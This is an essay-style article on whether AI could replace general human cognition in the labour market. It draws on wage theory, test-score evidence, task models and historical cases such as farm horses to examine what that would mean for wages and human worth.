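# General human cognition as a source of economic value: whether AI could replace it, and what that would mean for human worth

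## Where the question comes from and how wages are set

General cognition is the capacity to reason, plan, communicate and learn across many unrelated tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Almost every paid job draws on it, and people who lose one kind of work rely on it to take up another. Machines have so far taken over particular tasks, and general cognition has remained scarce. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers now argue about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could supply it, what would then happen to wages, and whether people whose labour earned little would be worth less in any sense that matters. These economic and ethical questions have been mixed together since the first electronic computers.

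The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised both parts of this question in 1947, while finishing *Cybernetics* (1948). He described the first industrial revolution as the devaluation of the human arm, since no labourer with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected a second revolution to devalue the brain in the same way, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters and dressmakers had survived the first. But he wrote that once the second revolution was complete, the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

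Someone would still hire a man to dig for pennies, but the steam shovel has pushed the price of moving earth so low that he could not earn enough to eat. Wiener compared mechanical labour to slave labour because anyone who competes with it has to work on the same terms. He said he did not know whether losing its drudgery would be good for humanity, but he objected to letting the market alone decide by counting the money saved.

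Wiener's answer was "a society based on human values other than buying or selling". He thought achieving it would take planning and struggle, and he took the matter to the labour unions. One or two senior people in the CIO, then one of the two big American union federations, listened sympathetically but could take it no further. In his view, union officials knew how to handle disputes over pay and conditions but were unprepared for questions about whether labour would exist at all. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a sequel for general readers, Wiener (1950) again warned against a purely selfish use of the new machines. The passage in *Cybernetics* does not explain how people with nothing to sell would get an income, but it shows that Wiener thought they would still have value without wages.

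Worry about machines and pay was already more than a century old. The economist David Ricardo at first believed that machinery would help workers, then changed his mind, probably because of what happened in textiles. Cotton became one of the largest industries in Britain, but the real wages of cotton weavers failed to rise for decades (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). By 1930, John Maynard Keynes was worried about "technological unemployment" (Akst, 2013, *Automation Anxiety*). In 1952 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that labour would become less and less important and that new industries could not employ everyone who wanted a job. Ricardo's case concerned one trade, which workers could leave, but Wiener's concerned the faculty they would use to do so.

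### Simon's reply

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Turing Award in computing and the Nobel prize in economics, announced with his collaborator Allen Newell that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create", in a speech quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Three years later the editors of an anniversary volume for Carnegie Tech's business school asked Simon to write on the question "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" In the essay, which Langlois quotes at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), Simon forecast that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations". He then argued that this forecast left open how firms would use the machines.

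The argument rests on comparative advantage, an idea that goes back to Ricardo. A worker or machine has an absolute advantage in a task if it does the task better than another, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less other work to do it, even if it does the task worse. Simon supposed that computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. One hour of computer time could then save a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of dictation, so a firm with limited computer time would save more labor by using it for bookkeeping. The firm ends up with fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, although the computer is faster at both jobs. Simon applied the same reasoning to executives, who might hand investment decisions to the computer and keep handling employees' grievances.

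The Principia Cybernetica Web entry *Principle of Comparative Advantage* gives the strong form of the claim in Simon's 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation*, that people and machines can both be fully employed whatever their relative productivity. Economists still build on this idea. Feng and Graetz base their model of how labour-replacing technology sorts workers and machines into jobs on a passage Simon published in 1960.

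Simon and Wiener could both be right, because Simon's example is about who does what work and Wiener's steam shovel is about what the work pays. The stenographer in Simon's example keeps a job, but the example doesn't specify the wage, which could be comfortable or too low to buy food, depending largely on how scarce the machines are.

Simon's 1960 essay also listed the places where people kept their greatest comparative advantage over machines. He put the brain first, as a "flexible general-purpose problem-solving device". The others were the flexible use of senses and hands, and legs that could carry all this over rough ground. Oddly, he also expected machines to duplicate the brain's problem-solving within about a decade, well before they matched the eyes, hands and legs. Had they done so, the first advantage would have been in doubt and people would have had to rely on the others. It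 did not happen on schedule, as Langlois notes of the 1970s. Langlois himself expected firms to go on building machines that were "idiots-savants", superb at well-defined jobs and useless elsewhere, because these would remain the economical kind to build. People would then keep the work that calls for judgement and for coping with surprises. That forecast depends on cost, so it would fail if a general system became cheaper than many specialised ones.

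When the economist Robert Heilbroner reviewed *The Shape of Automation* and worried about its long-run implications, Simon replied in a May 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books that he was preoccupied with his own generation and his children's. He argued that American unemployment, which was below 4 per cent and dropping after half a century of rapid technical progress, supported his view that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment. That record is good evidence about machines that took over farm and factory tasks, but it includes no machine that could do general-purpose thinking, because nobody had built one.

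### How a market sets a wage

Simon's reply and most later ones use a few economic ideas. The basic one is the task, a unit of work that makes up part of a job and can be done by a person or a machine. Answering a customer's complaint, for example, is one task in a shop manager's job. Economists used to describe production as a combination of certain amounts of labour and capital, such as machines and buildings. The Economist's *Robocolleague* (2013) describes an alternative favoured by the economist David Autor, in which a firm divides a series of tasks between capital and workers according to comparative advantage. On this view, a machine rarely replaces a whole worker at once, but takes over some tasks and changes the value of the rest.

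A machine's effect on that value depends on whether it is a substitute, which lowers demand for the work it replaces, or a complement, which makes the work it assists more productive. Digging machines were a substitute for the labourer with a shovel and a complement to the driver, whose work, as Langlois observes of the backhoe, took more skill than the digging had.

The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more hour of work, and in a competitive market the value of that extra output sets the wage. If one more hour of a baker's time brings a bakery £18 of extra sales after ingredients, the owner will pay up to £18 for it, and rival bakeries will bid the wage towards that figure. Average output per worker can therefore rise much more than wages. Langlois collects figures showing that ten men in Adam Smith's day made about 4,800 pins each a day, while by 1980 one person minding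 24 machines made about 6 million. Output per worker rose more than a thousandfold, but wages in pin-making did not, because pins became very cheap, most of the output now depended on the machines, and a factory could hire a machine-minder for roughly what other factories paid.

Labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. If a country earns 100 and pays 60 in wages, its labour share is 60 per cent. If it later earns 200 and pays 80 in wages, workers are richer but their share has fallen to 40 per cent. Evidence that labour share is falling therefore does not establish that wages are falling.

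Can better machines lower wages in general? Simon took this up in *The Shape of Automation*, and the economist Joshua Gans reconstructs the argument on the blog Digitopoly, in *An old result on automation and wages* (2019). Simon began with horses. When demand for horses fell, the number of horses soon fell too, whereas the number of people does not shrink to match the demand for labour. He therefore treated labour as the one fixed ingredient of production and capital as something savers can always supply more of. Suppose that one unit of a good takes *a* hours of labour and *b* units of capital, that the wage is *w* and the interest rate *r*, and that the good sells for 1. Competition makes costs equal the price:

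*w* × *a* + (1 + *r*) × *b* = 1

If *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.4 and the interest rate is 10 per cent, capital costs 0.44, which leaves 0.56 for half an hour of work, a wage of 1.12 an hour. If an invention cuts the capital needed to 0.3, capital costs 0.33, and the wage rises to 1.34 once competing producers have bid for the fixed supply of workers. If the invention instead cuts the labour needed to 0.4 hours, the wage rises to 1.40. Workers get the gain in both cases, because savers will provide more capital at the going interest rate but the supply of workers is fixed. Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning later reached a more general result without knowing of Simon's: under plausible assumptions, new technology is unlikely to cut every worker's wage, and it raises the average wage if investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods. The average can rise while some workers lose badly, so the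 cotton weavers are not a counterexample.

The result depends heavily on the interest rate staying constant. Simon granted that an invention which needed much more capital could make capital scarce, raise interest rates and lower real wages. The economist Ben Moll replied under Gans's post that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo had a model that breaks the result by making the supply of capital less than perfectly elastic, meaning that savers provide more only for a higher return. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) first takes the opposite extreme and holds capital fixed. In that version, automation lowers employment and the labour share and may lower wages, while the creation of new tasks has the opposite effect. If a technique needs no labour, *a* is zero and the wage drops out of its cost equation. This matters for AI because Simon's calculation covers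 inventions that reduce the need for labour, and his conclusion does not automatically extend to one that needs none.

In *The race between machines and humans*, Acemoglu and Restrepo answer Leontief by arguing that the dire predictions failed because people, unlike horses, have had a comparative advantage in the new and more complex tasks that keep appearing. This explains the past well, but it also means the future depends on people remaining better suited to new tasks than machines are.

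### Water and diamonds

A wage is a price, and prices are a poor guide to usefulness. Adam Smith gave the standard example in 1776: water is extremely useful but buys almost nothing, while a diamond has little practical use but buys a great deal. Economists worked out the explanation a century later. The first few litres of water a day keep a person alive, but later litres go to less important uses, such as rinsing the car. Where water is plentiful, its price reflects the small amount people would give for one more litre. Diamonds are scarce, so even the last one sold goes to somebody who wants it very much. A thirsty traveller in a desert would give more for water than for a diamond, although neither good has changed.

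General cognition has been scarce in this sense because only people could supply it, and each person has limited hours. If machines made it plentiful, the price of an hour of competent thinking could fall a long way while thinking remained as useful as ever. Society as a whole would gain from that, as it gains from cheap water, but people who earn their living by thinking might not.

### The argument in numbered premises

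With these terms in hand, the worry that runs from Wiener to the present can be set out in six lines:

1. General cognition is what makes human labour valuable.
2. Earlier machines did not supply general cognition.
3. AI can supply it, at a lower cost than people.
4. So most human labour will lose its price.
5. A person's worth depends on that price.
6. So most people will lose worth.

Premise 2 describes narrow automation, in which a machine takes over particular tasks while people keep the rest and move to new ones. Premise 3 describes a cognitive substitute, a system that can do most or all of the thinking tasks that employers pay for, including newly created ones, at a competitive cost. This is a stronger claim than Wiener's, which covered only the simpler and more routine decisions. Simon accepted something close to the technical half of premise 3 but denied that premise 4 followed.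 He was right that the first three premises are not enough to establish the fourth, which also requires assumptions such as that machines are plentiful enough to compete everywhere and that buyers do not mind whether a person or a machine does the work.

Measurements of wages, tasks and machine performance can support or weaken premises 1 to 4, which are economic. Premise 5 is an ethical claim that wage data cannot settle. It is also ambiguous, because "worth" can mean the price of someone's work, their contribution to other people, or a dignity that does not vary with usefulness.

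The two sets of premises are independent, so one can hold while the other fails. If premises 1 to 4 are true and 5 is false, most people face a serious loss of income, and perhaps of power, but their worth doesn't change. Wiener's remedy only makes sense on a view like this. If premise 5 is true and 4 is false, AI takes away nobody's worth, but anyone who accepts premise 5 must still accept that a care worker is worth less than a bond trader, and that both lose most of their worth when they retire.

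## Is general cognition what makes human labour valuable?

Premise 1 can mean that people with more cognitive ability earn more than people with less. It can also mean that employers pay for human labour at all because nearly every adult can reason, plan, communicate and learn well enough to take on most kinds of work. Economists have good evidence on pay differences, but simple algebra shows that this isn't evidence about the shared capacity.

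Suppose that an hour's pay in some country is

wage = *a* + *b* × *s*

where *s* is a worker's score on a reasoning test, counted in standard deviations above the average. (A person one standard deviation above the average is ahead of about 84 per cent of people.) If *a* is £20 and *b* is £3, the average worker earns £20 and someone one standard deviation higher earns £23. A survey of scores and wages can estimate *b*. But a capacity that every worker in the survey has cannot affect *b*, because it does not vary. Its effect is somewhere inside *a*, mixed with everything else the workers have in common, such as working hands and the luck of living in a rich country. For the same reason, no wage survey will ever find a premium for having a heart.

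So *b* could be zero even if people got the £20 entirely because of the shared capacity. This matters for AI because a machine that matched only the best reasoners would put their £3 at risk, and the £20 would be at risk if a machine matched what nearly everyone can do.

### What the term covers

In one shift, a night receptionist at a small hotel may check in a coach party, calm a guest whose room is too hot, find a plumber for a burst pipe and work out a booking system that head office installed that afternoon. She can cope with the burst pipe, which nobody trained her for, because she can understand what people tell her, decide what matters, make a plan and learn as she goes. These abilities make up general cognition, and she would bring them to a job in a school or a warehouse too.

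The *g* factor, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904, statistically summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. It differs from general cognition because it only captures how people compare with each other. If everybody in a town had exactly the same ability, there would be no *g* to find, though each resident might run a hotel perfectly well. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on earlier knowledge, is closer to general cognition but is only one part of it. A hotel receptionist uses it to solve a new problem with the booking system, but she also uses language and years of experience with tired guests.

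Expertise is knowledge or skill for a particular purpose, such as landing aircraft or drafting patents. General cognition differs from what economists call general human capital. Gary Becker used that term for training that raises a worker's output at many firms, not just at the firm that provides it. A law degree is general in Becker's sense, because thousands of firms would pay for it, but it prepares people for a fairly narrow set of tasks.

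Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, use "generalist cognition" in nearly the sense required for premise 1. They treat it as an input to production, like mechanical power, and argue that large language models (AI systems trained mainly on text) lower its unit cost as steam lowered the cost of mechanical work. An input can be cheap or expensive whether or not some people have more of it than others.

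### How much test scores add to pay

The widest evidence on pay differences comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tests adults on literacy, numeracy and problem solving and asks about their work. Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues used the survey's first round in *Returns to Skills around the World* (2013) to estimate that one extra standard deviation of numeracy went with 18 per cent higher pay among prime-age workers. The figure was 28 per cent in the United States and between 12 and 15 per cent in eight countries, including all the Nordic ones. It was lower where more workers belonged to unions, where the law protected jobs more strictly and where the public sector was larger. The pay premium for numeracy therefore depends partly on a country's institutions.

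The Hoover Institution's *The Evolution of Returns to Cognitive Skills Across Countries* (2026) found that the wage premium for numeracy averaged 16.7 per cent across 23 countries in 2023, down from 20.3 per cent in 2012, though it rose in a third of them. Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz, in an OECD chapter on the 2022–23 round, found a smaller premium of 11 per cent, probably in part because they compared people with the same years of schooling. When they also compared people in the same occupations and similar firms, it fell to 7 per cent. Numerate people tend to get into better-paid occupations, where they earn only somewhat more than their colleagues.

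In the OECD chapter, extra schooling brought almost no extra pay in elementary occupations such as cleaning and labouring, but workers with numeracy one standard deviation higher still earned about 5 per cent more. Employers seem to benefit from better reasoning even in jobs that require no qualifications.

Numeracy is a rather school-like skill, and the 2022–23 round of PIAAC added a test of something nearer to general cognition, called "adaptive problem solving". *Presentations from the PIAAC Conference 2025* (2025), from the German social science institute GESIS, describes this as monitoring and changing one's strategy as demands shift and new information arrives. Skills Builder, an organisation that promotes such skills, calculated that across eleven countries, scoring one standard deviation higher on the test went with between 4 per cent (Poland) and 16 per cent (Chile) more pay, which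 is in the same range as for numeracy.

All these figures are associations, so they include the effects of other advantages clever people tend to have, such as well-connected parents, that the researchers did not control for.

Ability tests also predict how well people do a job once they have it, but less well than psychologists long believed. For more than two decades the standard estimate of the correlation between general ability tests and job performance was 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues cut it to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). The dispute is over how much to adjust the raw correlation. Researchers can observe the performance only of people who got the job. If the employer hired by test score, those people's scores vary less than the applicants' did, which weakens the observed correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett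 and colleagues argued that in many of the underlying studies employers had tested their existing staff, so little adjustment was needed. Test scores account for about 26 per cent of the variation in rated performance on the old estimate and about 10 per cent on the new one.

### The top of the pay scale

The best-paid people do not necessarily have the highest cognitive ability. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the pay of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the army's compulsory test, which they took before starting their careers. The link was strong overall, but above about €60,000 a year average ability stopped rising, at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The researchers had expected something like this, on the theory that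 family background and accumulated advantages matter more than ability at the top.

Finland gave its conscripts a similar test, but the Finnish data do not show the plateau found in Sweden. Terviö's preliminary draft *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) matched scores to earnings at ages 35 to 45 and found that the link got steeper near the top. About 29 per cent of the best-paid 1 per cent of Finnish men had scored in the highest of the nine bands. Terviö could not explain why two such similar countries differ, and until someone does, the Swedish plateau is weak support for any general claim about high earners.

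The two datasets agree about the lowest-paid 40 per cent of men, whose average scores hardly change as pay rises. Differences in pay within this group therefore have little to do with test scores.

### Social skill

Swedish conscripts took a cognitive test and were interviewed by a psychologist, who judged whether they could cope with armed combat and gave high marks for persistence, social skill and emotional stability. *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability* (Lindqvist and Vestman, 2009) linked both scores to the later wages of 14,703 men born between 1965 and 1974. One standard deviation on the interview went with 9 per cent higher wages, and one standard deviation on the cognitive test with 5 per cent. The difference was much larger at the bottom of the labour market, where a better interview score cut the chance of being among the lowest-earning tenth by 4.7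 percentage points, while a better test score cut it by 0.2 points after controlling for the interview score. The published version (Lindqvist and Vestman, 2011) also found that the cognitive test was the better predictor for skilled workers and for earnings above the median.

Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues (2018), in *The rising return to non-cognitive skill*, studied Swedish men aged 38 to 42 and found that the private-sector return to the interview score doubled from about 7 to about 14 per cent per standard deviation between 1992 and 2013. The return to the cognitive test was fairly steady, then declined a little after 2000. The study built on work by the economist David Deming, who found in 2017 that American employment and wages grew faster in occupations that call for social skill. Deming explains this by comparative advantage within teams. Handing tasks to the colleague best placed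 to do them takes time and goodwill, and socially skilled people need less of both. Their skill is worth more when a team's work changes more from day to day.

This counts against the idea that employers mainly pay for what IQ tests measure, but less clearly against premise 1. Persuading a customer or reading a colleague's mood takes reasoning and communication, which are part of general cognition as defined here. Lindqvist and Vestman grant that most of the traits they call non-cognitive involve some form of cognition. Other traits in the interview score, such as persistence and steadiness under stress, fit the definition less well. Some economists cited by Lindqvist and Vestman regard persistence as a preference that employers happen to like rather than a skill.

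Hermo, Päällysaho and colleagues (2022), in *Labor Market Returns and the Evolution of Cognitive Skills*, found that Swedish employers came to pay more for logical reasoning relative to vocabulary. This fits the view that the market rewards reasoning more than knowledge, at least knowledge of words.

### Autor and Thompson's rival account

None of these premiums is big enough to explain most of the spread in pay. At Hanushek's average rate, a worker two standard deviations above another in numeracy would earn about 39 per cent more. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), a set of lecture slides, compares the median American air traffic controller, who earns $137,380 a year, with the median crossing guard, who earns $36,370. Both make quick decisions to prevent fatal accidents, but the controller earns nearly four times as much.

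In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, David Autor compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards to argue that expertise is "the primary source of labor's value" in rich countries. If Autor is right, premise 1 names the wrong source of value. Expertise earns a premium only if it is scarce and serves a goal that somebody will pay for, which most card tricks don't (Autor's example in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, 2024). Controllers' expertise is scarce because it takes years to learn, whereas most American states require no formal training for crossing guards. Most controllers could do a crossing guard's job tomorrow, but hardly any crossing guards could do a controller's.

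Autor and Thompson (2025), the paper behind the slides, models this by treating an occupation as a bundle of tasks that one worker has to perform together, ranked by the expertise they need. A worker can do every task at or below their own level and none above it. In this model, automating the easy tasks leaves the hard ones, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If the hard tasks are automated instead, more people qualify and pay falls.

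In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson tested this with a measure of expertise that did not depend on their own opinion of each job. They scored the wording of official task descriptions, counting a task as more expert when its description used words that are rare in ordinary English and appear only in particular fields, such as plumbing or ornithology. Across 303 American occupations, wages were 16 to 31 per cent higher for each additional standard deviation of expertise, even after allowing for education and type of occupation.

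Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk whose routine work was largely taken over by computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost the simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, and their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the checking and pricing and kept the counting and stacking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number nearly tripled. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because firms needed only so much accounting, rather than because fewer people qualified. It is harder to explain in that way why the two groups' pay moved in opposite directions.

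A weakness of the account is that a count of rare words cannot distinguish expertise that is scarce because it is hard to learn from expertise that is scarce because the law or a professional body limits who may practise. Autor blames part of the high price of medicine, law and university teaching on what he calls guilds. The count also doesn't cleanly separate expertise from demanding thought. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, built an index of how much each occupation calls for skills such as critical thinking, mathematics and judgement, and found that it had a correlation of 0.78 with the logarithm of average wages. An air traffic controller would score high on both this index and the count of rare words.

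### Where the two accounts meet

Autor and Thompson assume that practically every worker can do what they call generic tasks, such as boxing light items or greeting customers. They call these tasks generic only because most adults can do them with almost no training, and they add in a footnote that the tasks need "sophisticated human capabilities that are, even now, at the frontier of automation". They therefore disagree with premise 1 less than it seems. They agree that the shared capacity is remarkable and that employers depend on it, but they deny that it earns a premium. It cannot, because a premium is extra pay relative to other people, who have the same capacity.

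Expertise explains why the controller earns $101,010 more than the crossing guard, but not why the guard earns $36,370. Inventory clerks lost the expert half of their job to machines, which in the algebra above reduced *b* but left *a* unchanged. Their pay fell by 13 per cent, and employers were still willing to pay the lower wage to nearly a million more people. Losing scarce expertise pushes a wage down towards, but not below, what any capable adult can get.

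People also use general cognition to acquire expertise. In *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* (2025), Moh Hosseinioun and colleagues looked at which skills American occupations require together. They found that jobs that need an advanced skill nearly always need certain broad skills too, such as reading comprehension, while many jobs need only the broad skills. They then followed about 70 million job changes and found that specialised skills built on this broad base were associated with higher pay and longer education than specialised skills that stand apart from it. This does not prove that the broad skills cause the higher pay, but it fits the ordinary experience of training. A hospital can train a capable adult to be a surgeon, but the training takes about fifteen years, and that time is scarce.

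Surgeons therefore need general cognition both to do their daily work and to complete their training. A machine could affect their pay by doing the work or by making the expertise quicker to acquire.

### What else employers buy

Simon's 1960 list included flexible hands and legs as well as the brain. Employers of roofers and hotel cleaners pay for physical ability along with the mind that directs it. Physical ability is common, though, and in the OECD survey people who used physical strength and dexterity more at work earned less than otherwise similar people. By contrast, the OECD's *Why skills use matters* reports that, within the same occupation, hourly pay was 6 per cent higher for each additional standard deviation in how much workers influenced others.

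Some employers pay for a worker's presence, which is not quite the same as paying for manual labour. Parents pay a babysitter mostly to be there, a night watchman may do nothing for a month, and a shop with nobody behind the counter loses stock.

Trust also makes human labour valuable, and it takes time to build. Clients stay with a financial adviser they have known for twenty years even when a stranger offers the same advice for less. Hasan and colleagues expect relationships and the ability to oversee machines to become more valuable as routine thinking gets cheaper.

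Someone also has to be answerable for the work. If a bridge falls, a court can ask the engineer who signed it off why. The signature may take a minute and need no new thought, but the client cannot do without it, and in many countries only a licensed human can provide it. The client pays partly for expertise and partly for a person whom the law can punish.

Most jobs need several of these things at once, which complicates premise 1. When a cake needs both eggs and flour, it makes no sense to ask what fraction of it is due to the eggs. We can ask what would happen if eggs became almost free, but the answer depends on whether flour is still expensive.

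### Four jobs

A useful test is to remove one ingredient of a job at a time and see what the job would still be worth to an employer.

A crossing guard needs almost no scarce expertise. The school wants a visible adult whom drivers will obey, who can judge a gap in the traffic, and who can work out what to do when a child runs back for a dropped shoe. Traffic lights have handled the routine part of the job for a century. The rest takes general cognition and presence, and the school has to pay for both because the same adult could be stacking shelves or answering phones instead. The breadth of general cognition therefore helps set the wage directly, since people who can learn most jobs can move between them, and employers of ordinary labour have to compete for them. The expertise account correctly predicts that the wage is low, but the general cognition that most people share is a large part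 of why it isn't close to nothing.

The surgeon's case is nearly the reverse. Without surgical training, the person would earn nothing from the hospital, though they could still earn a living elsewhere. The pay reflects scarce skill, much of it in the hands, and a legal monopoly on performing surgery. Wong gives a surgeon's sense of touch as an example of knowledge that comes only from doing and isn't held in any written record. Surgeons also need general cognition to improvise when the anatomy isn't what the scan suggested, and to explain this to the family afterwards. But that isn't why they earn more than crossing guards, who can also improvise and explain.

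Translators are the clearest case, because most of them deliver only text, so manual skill and physical presence hardly matter. Their expertise is knowing two languages and a subject well. Its scarcity depends on where they are, so fluent Danish earns a premium in Chicago but not in Copenhagen. If software supplies that expertise cheaply, the expertise account predicts that a translator's pay will drop towards the generic wage, as the inventory clerks' did, but not to zero, since the translator can still learn another job. Pay would fall further only if a machine could also learn that other job at a competitive cost. A sworn translator of court documents can also still sell a signature that the court accepts.

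Care work is the hardest case for the view that pay tracks the use of general cognition. In a single morning visit to an elderly man, a home carer may notice that he hasn't touched last night's dinner, work out that his new tablets are making him sick, talk him into the shower, lift him safely and then ring his daughter without alarming her. Few office jobs mix so many unrelated tasks, and the carer also needs physical ability and the man's trust. Yet Autor lists personal care among the lowest-paid work in rich countries, reasoning that most able-bodied adults can do it with little training. Tight public budgets and weak bargaining power probably lower the pay further. The job uses a great deal of general cognition, but the market pays little for it because it is plentiful, just as water is useful but cheap in Adam Smith's example.

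### How much of premise 1 survives

Premise 1 is mostly wrong if it is read as a claim about pay differences. Higher cognitive test scores raise pay by something like 10 to 20 per cent for each standard deviation, but social skill has about as large an effect in the Swedish data, and scarce expertise explains pay gaps that neither comes close to explaining.

The claim about the shared capacity is better supported, though the evidence is indirect. No economy has yet had a source of general cognition other than people, so there are no wage data to test the claim directly. Illness provides partial evidence. Advanced dementia can leave a person's strength and dexterity largely intact and still make almost any paid job impossible, whereas a pilot who loses a licence can still do many other jobs. The need is a matter of degree, since many people with intellectual disabilities hold jobs, often with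 some support. But no other single ingredient of labour is required so widely, since translators barely use their hands and crossing guards need no specialist knowledge.

Nearly all paid work needs general cognition, but general cognition alone doesn't determine what the work pays. A crossing guard in Malawi has the same general cognition as one in Massachusetts and earns a small fraction as much, because wages also depend on the machines, institutions and productive neighbours around the worker. Still, as long as only people can supply general cognition, it keeps up the wages of those who have nothing scarcer to sell. Autor and Thompson accept that if machines ended the scarcity of human labour itself, and not just of particular skills, most people "would have nothing to sell", which is very nearly Wiener's phrase of 1948.

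## Why automating single tasks differs from replacing general cognition

Looms, steam shovels and spreadsheets all took work away from people, but none of them could do the jobs that displaced workers went to next. Premise 2 is only this claim, and hardly anyone disputes it. Economists disagree about why wages recovered after each wave of machines. If they recovered because the machines lacked general cognition, history is a poor guide to the effects of a machine that has it. If they recovered for some other reason, wages might recover again.

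### What a machine does to a wage

Economists usually approach this distinction with Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model. For example, an economy might need 100 tasks and spend the same amount on each. If people do 60 of them and machines do 40, workers get 60 per cent of income. If output is worth £100 a day per worker, the daily wage is £60.

Firms then buy machines that can do 6 of the 60 human tasks. People keep 54, and their share of income falls to 54 per cent, which is the displacement effect. Output also rises, because firms buy the machines only if they cost less than the workers. This is the productivity effect. If the machines are only slightly cheaper and output rises to £102, the wage falls to £55. If they are much cheaper and output rises to £120, the wage rises to £65. The wage stays the same if output rises to about £111. Workers are therefore worse off with a machine that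 adds little output than with one that takes the same tasks and adds a lot.

The model also includes new tasks. Suppose firms create six tasks that people do better than machines, and these replace six old ones that machines used to do. People again do 60 of the 100 tasks, and even with output at £102 the wage is £61. Acemoglu and Restrepo's main example is the late nineteenth century, when railways replaced stagecoaches and cranes replaced dockers, but these changes also created work for engineers, repairers, conductors and managers.

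In the model, automation and the invention of new tasks might balance because automation makes labour cheaper, which makes it more profitable to invent new work for people and less profitable to automate further. This correction can fail if automating has become permanently easier than inventing new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, add that firms automate every task if machines are cheap enough relative to wages in the long run.

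New job titles provide evidence of new tasks. In 2000, about 70 per cent of America's roughly one million software developers held titles that were new. Across 330 occupations, those whose share of new titles was 10 percentage points higher at the start of a decade grew about 5 per cent more over the next ten years. This extra growth accounts for about half the rise in American employment between 1980 and 2007. Some of the link may run the other way, since a growing occupation has more reason to create new titles. The data also come from a period when no machine could have done most of the new jobs.

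### Nine-tenths of a job

Within a single job, automation can help workers until it replaces them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that when machines do 90 per cent of a job, a person can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 per cent. If machines do a share *s* of the work, an hour of human labour supports 1/(1 − *s*) times as much output as before, which is twice as much at 50 per cent, ten times at 90 and a hundred times at 99. At 100 per cent the formula is undefined, because the output no longer needs any human labour.

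Suppose a surveyor charges £400 per house and spends ten hours on each, one on site and nine at a desk. If software takes over the desk work, she can survey ten houses in the time one used to take. At the old fee she would earn £4,000 for those ten hours, but other surveyors have the software too, so competition pulls the fee down towards £40 plus the cost of the software. The effect on jobs then depends on how many more surveys buyers order at the lower price. They might, for example, order surveys of houses they are only half interested in. If they order ten times as many, every surveyor stays busy, but if they order three times as many, seven surveyors in ten need other work.

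Now suppose a drone takes over the visit and a complete report costs £5. A surveyor who did everything by hand could charge £5 for ten hours' work, or 50p an hour, which puts her in the same position as Wiener's labourer competing with the steam shovel. She had gained from the software only because it left her one hour of work to do. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) extends the point to whole economies, with partial automation raising demand for human work on the remaining steps and full automation lowering it.

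### Farm workers and horses

The seven surveyors in ten can look for another job, as farm workers did. Amodei notes that 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago. According to the economists Steckel and White, the number of American farm workers fell from a peak of 13 million in 1910 to about 6 million a century later. Because the population more than tripled over that time, their share of it fell from about 14 per cent to about 2 per cent. Most of those who left, or their children, found work in factories and later in offices, often in jobs that had not existed when tractors arrived.

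The number of horses and mules in the United States, by contrast, fell by 88 per cent, from 26,493,000 in 1915 to 3,089,000 in 1960, according to *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007). These totals are often rounded to 26 million and 3 million and quoted as if they covered only horses. A 1944 newspaper item, *Less Horses*, puts horses alone at 21,431,000 at the start of 1915. The 1960 figure is probably a little low, since the government's later surveys left out horses kept for recreation. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), an Agriculture Department report, gives similar figures of nearly 26 million in 1920 and under 3.4 million in 1958.

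Until then, new technology had increased the demand for horses. American horse and mule numbers grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways replaced the stagecoach, according to a passage by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes a similar pattern in England. A horse could pull about fifty times as much on a canal as on a road, and some people expected canals to put horses out of work, but cheap transport brought far more goods to move. Railways cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in about three years. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, largely because horses carried people and parcels to and from the stations.

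The petrol engine was slow to replace the farm horse. An American tractor booklet of 1915 promised that farmers would always keep some horses for the light jobs, and for decades they did. Olmstead and Rhode's *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* describes a long stage in which farms used both, mostly because early tractors were so limited. In 1940 most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Csorba found that work animals still did light jobs such as pulling planters and cultivators in 1956, but two-thirds of the farms that used them did so on fewer than ten days a year. Too little of this work remained to pay for the animals' keep.

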